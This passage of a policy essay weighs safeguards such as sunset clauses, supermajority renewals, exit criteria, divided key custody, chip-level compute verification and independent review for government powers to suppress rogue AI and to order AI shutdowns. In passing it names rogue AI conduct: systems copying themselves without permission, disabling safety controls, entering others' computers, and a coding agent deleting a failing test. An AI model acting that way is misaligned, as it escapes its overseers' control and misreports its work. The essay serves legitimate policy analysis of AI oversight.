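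Other critics dispute the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, from the same forum, describes Bostrom's plan as a supposed antidote for everything. A commenter replied, fairly, that Bostrom later discusses the downsides of surveillance and would agree that the risk of totalitarianism is enormous.

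In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism increases the number of people willing to destroy civilisation, so expanded surveillance could create some of the enemies it is meant to stop. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is thin evidence for it. With rogue AI, it would work through people rather than the AI itself, because people who resent being watched might help the AI spread.

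Bostrom's argument fits the suppression of rogue AI less well than it might appear. It justifies extreme measures only where a single failure is catastrophic and monitoring is reliable enough to prevent nearly all failures. Suppression assumes that some rogue systems will always exist and that society can tolerate them at a low level. If one surviving copy could devastate civilisation, suppression would be the wrong policy. Otherwise, the potential damage from a single failure is much smaller, and people should accept a much smaller loss of liberty to prevent it.

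### Preparing narrow powers early

Bostrom also argues that a reliable monitoring system takes years to build, while a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. This argument applies to smaller threats too. He suggests that building a system carefully in calm conditions could even lower the risk of totalitarianism, if it replaces a worse one that frightened officials would otherwise improvise. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He recommends technical safeguards, such as a system that operates only when several independent parties agree, and thinks it may be prudent to start with narrow measures in the most dangerous fields.

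A law prepared in advance for rogue AI could let the government disconnect an identified server with a judge's approval, but give it no power to search for unidentified ones. The June order gives some support for preparing powers in advance, since the government probably had to stretch an export law written for other purposes. The history of crisis legislation also gives some support. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, while Australia's much longer debate over its intelligence agency's questioning powers produced better safeguards.

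Bostrom himself quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras that the state installs in every home but turns on only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that even if officials respected the rule for years, "such an architecture of surveillance, once established, would be difficult to dismantle". The warning applies most strongly to equipment with wide reach, such as a system for reading traffic, and much less to a legal power to act against one named machine, which leaves no general capability behind.

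There is less evidence that an early law prevents a worse one later. Britain already had the Terrorism Act 2000 when Parliament approved indefinite detention of foreign suspects in 2001. Even the 2000 Act, which Parliament passed in calm conditions, included the broad section 44 search power.

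## Limits that could be built in

Authorisations for section 44 searches lapsed after 28 days, but the police kept issuing new ones for years. A time limit does little if the people who want a power can easily renew it. Legislators can make renewal harder, specify in advance when a power must end, or restrict what officials learn.

### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* that extending an emergency should require increasingly large majorities of legislators. After a major terrorist attack, the government could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless legislators extended it.

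| Period | Support required |
|---|---|
| First two or three months after the government's week or two | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

At the last stage, extending the emergency would take 80% of the vote, so just over a fifth of the members could end it. Ackerman expects that few legislatures could keep reaching 80% for long unless attacks continued. A government that will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use its powers sparingly. To stop it from hiding embarrassing facts before each vote, opposition members would have a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to every document. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact details.

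French votes give a rough idea of how the rule might work. In May 2016, six months into the state of emergency, a nearly empty National Assembly extended it by 46 votes to 20. Ackerman's timetable would have required at least 70% by then, and the vote fell just short, so the emergency would have ended that month. More members might have turned up, though, if the result had been in doubt. After the Nice attack in July, the Assembly voted for another extension by 489 to 26, enough to meet any of the thresholds. Under the rule, France would probably have had about seven weeks of ordinary law.

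South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the restrictions a month at a time without a vote, and they lasted two years. A voting rule therefore has to cover every law that gives the government similar powers.

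Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that short states of emergency suit counterterrorism. Much of the useful work, such as translating and comparing information, is dull and continuous, and it needs narrow but permanent powers. Ackerman's scheme would instead provide broad, largely undefined powers for a few months. If Congress defined them in advance, they might not fit the next attack, but if it waited, it would have to define them when panic was greatest.

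Tribe and Gudridge also worry that a ready-made emergency procedure would tempt politicians to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the families that this was not an emergency. If an attack came every five years and each led to six months of emergency rule, the country would spend a tenth of its time under such rule. Repeated votes might also push legislators towards extremes, as discussion sometimes does in like-minded groups. Ackerman replied that such findings apply better to juries than to legislatures, and Tribe and Gudridge concede that nobody can know in advance.

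Limits designed for short emergencies are poorly suited to continuous work, and this matters most for rogue AI, because suppressing it would take daily work for years. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal could limit a drastic temporary measure, such as disconnecting part of a network, but it would be a poor way to govern routine inspections of data centres.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy, because politicians who exploit panic to gain lasting powers would have little reason to pass a law that stops them. Congress did pass such a law in 1976, soon after Watergate, so legislators sometimes bind future presidents. But according to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, all three of that law's main safeguards have proved ineffective, which suggests that Vermeule is at least right that it is hard to make the limits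 last.

Simpler proposals would be easier to pass. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, recommends that presidential emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend them. The Cato Institute would let emergencies under the main economic sanctions law last 90 days and require Congress to approve them every year after that. Under either rule, an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, whereas today the president can renew it alone.

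### Exit criteria

Exit criteria are conditions, set when a government power is created, under which that power must be reduced or ended. They address a gap in the response to the September 2001 attacks, in which nobody had a duty to decide whether the threat was over.

Northern Ireland shows that built-in limits can work when the threat is terrorism. In 2003 the British and Irish governments published a list of security measures that Britain would remove once paramilitary groups had given up violence. The IRA ordered an end to its armed campaign in July 2005. Within days Britain announced a two-year timetable for cutting the garrison to 5,000 soldiers, taking down watchtowers and ending the terrorism laws that applied only to Northern Ireland. An independent commission monitored both the paramilitaries and the government. The army's operation, which had begun in 1969, ended on schedule on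 31 July 2007. Trials without juries partly survived, because Parliament replaced the old system with a narrower one and has repeatedly renewed it.

The IRA had leaders who could order its members to stop, but rogue AI would have no such leaders, so the criteria for ending surveillance would have to rest on measurements. Suppose a law relaxes household monitoring once fewer than ten devices in a million contain a rogue system. Inspectors check a random sample of a million devices with a test that finds every copy. If four or fewer devices contain one, the inspectors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below ten in a million. If five or more do, they can't be that confident, and the monitoring continues until the next survey.

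A programme might find nothing because it does not work, and this criterion would not end it. A second criterion could, for example, end any monitoring programme that has not found any rogue systems in three years that other methods had missed. The NSA's phone-records programme would probably have failed a similar test.

Legislators would choose these numbers before they knew much about the threat, and an agency could influence the survey's results by deciding how to search. An outside body should therefore run the survey. Ní Aoláin notes that, under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state that suspends rights bears the burden of showing that the situation is exceptional and temporary. Exit criteria could follow the same principle, so that a power lapses unless the agency produces the evidence for keeping it.

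### Purpose limits and divided custody

A purpose limit restricts data to the use that justified collecting it. Stating an official purpose was not enough to keep immigration officers from getting airport passenger data. A stronger limit bans all other uses and keeps the data out of court if officials break the ban.

Germany's motorway toll system records where lorries go, and the law forbids even the police to seize those records for other purposes. In 2005 the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted to allow their use in investigations of serious crime, but the ban stayed in place.

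A later legislature can always repeal a limit on how data may be used, and it is most likely to do so when people are frightened. US law promised to keep census records confidential, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau then helped the government locate Japanese Americans.

Divided custody means that no single office can use a power or open a set of records alone. It addresses the danger of one agency both holding the data and deciding when to search it. Cryptography can enforce the division. Suppose the key to some traffic records is the number 7. An official draws the line y = 7 + 3x, gives one point on it to each of three custodians, and destroys the original:

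- A court gets the point (1, 10).
- The agency gets (2, 13).
- An independent inspector gets (3, 16).

Any two custodians can redraw the line and find that it passes through 7 where x is zero. One custodian alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use far larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that gives a single custodian no hint of the answer. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, similarly splits the backup of an important key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it.

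When a key is divided among custodians, the choice of custodians matters as much as the mathematics. The Clipper Chip of 1993 used a divided key, but the Treasury and an agency of the Commerce Department were to hold the two halves, and both answered to the president. Divided custody can also cause delay if a custodian is unavailable. It controls only the first access, because an official who has lawfully opened the records can copy them.

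### Proving a fact without disclosing the work

The safest option is not to collect records at all. Privacy-preserving verification lets an inspector confirm a fact about a computation without seeing the computation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could report how much computing a job used, what data or training techniques went into it, or where a model was deployed.

Suppose a university has to show that one of its chips has stayed below a legal limit on computing. A future chip could prove it in these steps:

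1. The manufacturer seals a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. The secret key produces digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key but nobody else can forge.
2. A protected counter in the chip adds up its calculations. The counter only goes up, so the university cannot reset it.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number and asks whether the total is below the limit.
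4. The chip compares the two figures internally. It then signs a message containing the answer "yes" and the inspector's random number, which prevents the university from reusing an old answer.
5. The inspector checks the signature. It confirms that this chip stayed below the limit, but reveals nothing about its programs, users or results.

The chip could also sign a fingerprint of the program it is running, a short code calculated from the whole file. An inspector could check the fingerprint against a list of approved programs but could not reconstruct the program from it.

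This method requires the inspector to trust the manufacturer and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a child can prove that she has found a character in a crowded picture by covering the page with a much larger sheet of cardboard that has one small hole. Her friend sees the character but not where on the page he is. The owner of an AI model would calculate a proof that a hidden computation followed the stated rules.

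Engineers have built some of these parts but not others:

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Signed report of the software a machine has loaded | On sale in some Intel, AMD and Nvidia products |
| Protection against an owner who opens the machine | Weak; in 2025 researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000 |
| Zero-knowledge proof for a large language model | Shown in a laboratory in 2024; a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes |
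| Tamper-resistant counter for AI calculations | Designed, but without a working prototype |
| Chip that runs only with a current licence | Designed |

The counter is the biggest gap in the university example. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. But they would be physically exposed.
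- A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but everything depends on one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- The counters that Nvidia's chips already contain. These would be cheapest, but engineers made them for finding faults, and they offer the least protection against a dishonest owner.

Ansari argues that no chip will resist every attack, so regulators should aim for hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This seems reasonable for chips at a university or company that inspectors can visit, but it would help little with chips they cannot find.

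O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that perform certain operations only while they hold a valid licence. If the regulator did nothing, the licence would expire and the chip would stop performing those operations. Owners would then have to justify using their own machines, whereas under a sunset clause officials have to justify keeping a power. A chip that only reports what an inspector asks for is therefore much safer for civil liberties.

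### Independent review

Review by outsiders with security clearance addresses the problem of agencies judging their own powers in secret.

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is usually a senior barrister who does the job part-time. The reviewer sees secret papers and writes a report every year on how officials have used the main terrorism laws, and ministers must put the report before Parliament. But the Home Secretary chooses the reviewer, and the reviewer has no power to stop what officials do.

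Independent review has had mixed results. Lord Carlile repeatedly criticised section 44 searches, but they continued until the Strasbourg ruling ended them. David Anderson had more success with *A Question of Trust* (2015), which recommended that judges approve warrants for intercepting communications. In 2016 Parliament required a judge's approval as well as a minister's for most such warrants. Anderson's advice came when Parliament was about to rewrite the law anyway, which is a good reason to schedule a review shortly before a power expires.

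The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Its reports on phone-records collection and Section 702 are among the best public evidence on any surveillance programme. In September 2023 its three Democratic members recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans' messages, while the two Republicans dissented.

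In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One Republican remained and another seat was already vacant, so the board lost its quorum. A federal judge ruled in May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but in July an appeals court let them stand while it considered the case.

Presidents and the Senate had left the board's seats unfilled before. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and no quorum from January 2017 until October 2018. A president who dislikes its work can disable it without asking Congress to change the law.

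Congress could instead assign the review to someone the president cannot dismiss. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such a reviewer could investigate and report but could not block a shutdown order. Intelligence agencies might also be slower to share secrets with an office that works for Congress. Such a reviewer would still be more useful than a board without a quorum.

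### Amending the AI Kill Switch Act

Emergency orders under the bill have no end date, and the only deadline for reviewing an order applies to the Secretary who issued it. The five amendments below would address these and other gaps. Their time periods are illustrative.

| Amendment | Speed or secrecy lost | Defender's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Each order expires after 15 days unless the Secretary makes a new written finding | Officials must review the evidence every two weeks | A serious flaw may take months to fix, and the company could just wait |
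| An order lapses after seven days unless a judge confirms it | None in the first week; then officials must show a court their evidence | Judges cannot assess an AI system in a week |
| Suspended users get a hearing within ten days, and compensation for mistakes | Staff time; users may learn what made officials suspicious | One order could affect millions of people |
| Officials publish their reasons within three days | Outsiders learn that a flaw exists | Attackers would look for the same flaw in other models |
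| The power to issue orders ends after three years unless Congress renews it | None until the expiry date | The law could lapse during a crisis |

An expiry date on an order would not force a dangerous system back into use, because the Secretary could renew the order for as long as the evidence supported it. A company that did nothing but wait for the order to expire would give her that evidence. The U.S. House bill already requires the company to preserve the model's weights, so it could restore the service once the order ended.

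Court review within a week has a precedent in FISA, which lets the Attorney General begin emergency surveillance without a court order but requires an application to the court within seven days. The appeals court that would hear cases under the bill also reviews terrorist designations, partly on classified evidence that the designated group never sees. Judges usually defer to the government in those cases, so they would probably confirm most shutdown orders too. The main benefit of review would be to make officials put their evidence in writing early.

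Later review can be stronger but prevent less harm. Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* describes the Supreme Court's ruling that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. By then the government had collected roughly $166 billion that the customs agency expected to refund. A refund can repay an importer, but it would do little for a hospital that had lost its AI system during an emergency.

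The right to a hearing could be limited to people whose accounts officials had singled out, since everyone else would get the service back when the order ended. This would address the objection about millions of users, which is fair if everyone gets a hearing. Ackerman proposes full compensation for innocent people the state detains in an emergency, and the same principle could apply to suspended users who suffer a serious loss. The amendment should also remove breaches of a company's terms of service as a ground for suspension.

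Officials could publish their reasons, including the trigger, the action and the expiry date, without explaining how to reproduce the flaw. A judge could allow them to withhold technical details from the public for 90 days, while Congress and an independent reviewer received the full version at once. Attackers would still learn that something was wrong, but they would learn that anyway from the sudden loss of a major AI service.

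A sunset clause need not weaken companies' ability to shut their systems down. Nathaniel Moran, the bill's co-sponsor, argues in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office, that humans must "keep the capability to control the technology we build". Congress could make the duty to maintain that capability permanent but let the Secretary's power to order its use expire. Because sunset clauses have a mixed record, the independent reviewer should report six months before the expiry date. Orders already in force should end within 15 days of a lapse, so that a transition clause could not extend them for months as one did for Section 702. The power could still lapse during a crisis, but Congress could reduce that risk by setting the expiry date well away from an election.

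These five changes leave the triggers for an order as broad as before. In *Clarity Before Crisis*, an essay on financial regulation, Menon (2026) argues that emergency laws should define factual triggers and limit the available tools from the start, because courts cannot make up for a vague statute. By that standard, the "loss-of-control" trigger needs rewriting. It could require that a system has copied itself without permission, disabled a safety control or entered someone else's computers, which would exclude a coding agent that only deletes a failing test. Defenders of the broad trigger could object that a list written in 2026 will miss things systems do in 2029, but the three-year expiry would give Congress a date for updating it.

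The amended Act should also make its own procedure the only way for the government to order an AI model shut down, so that officials cannot use an export-control letter instead.
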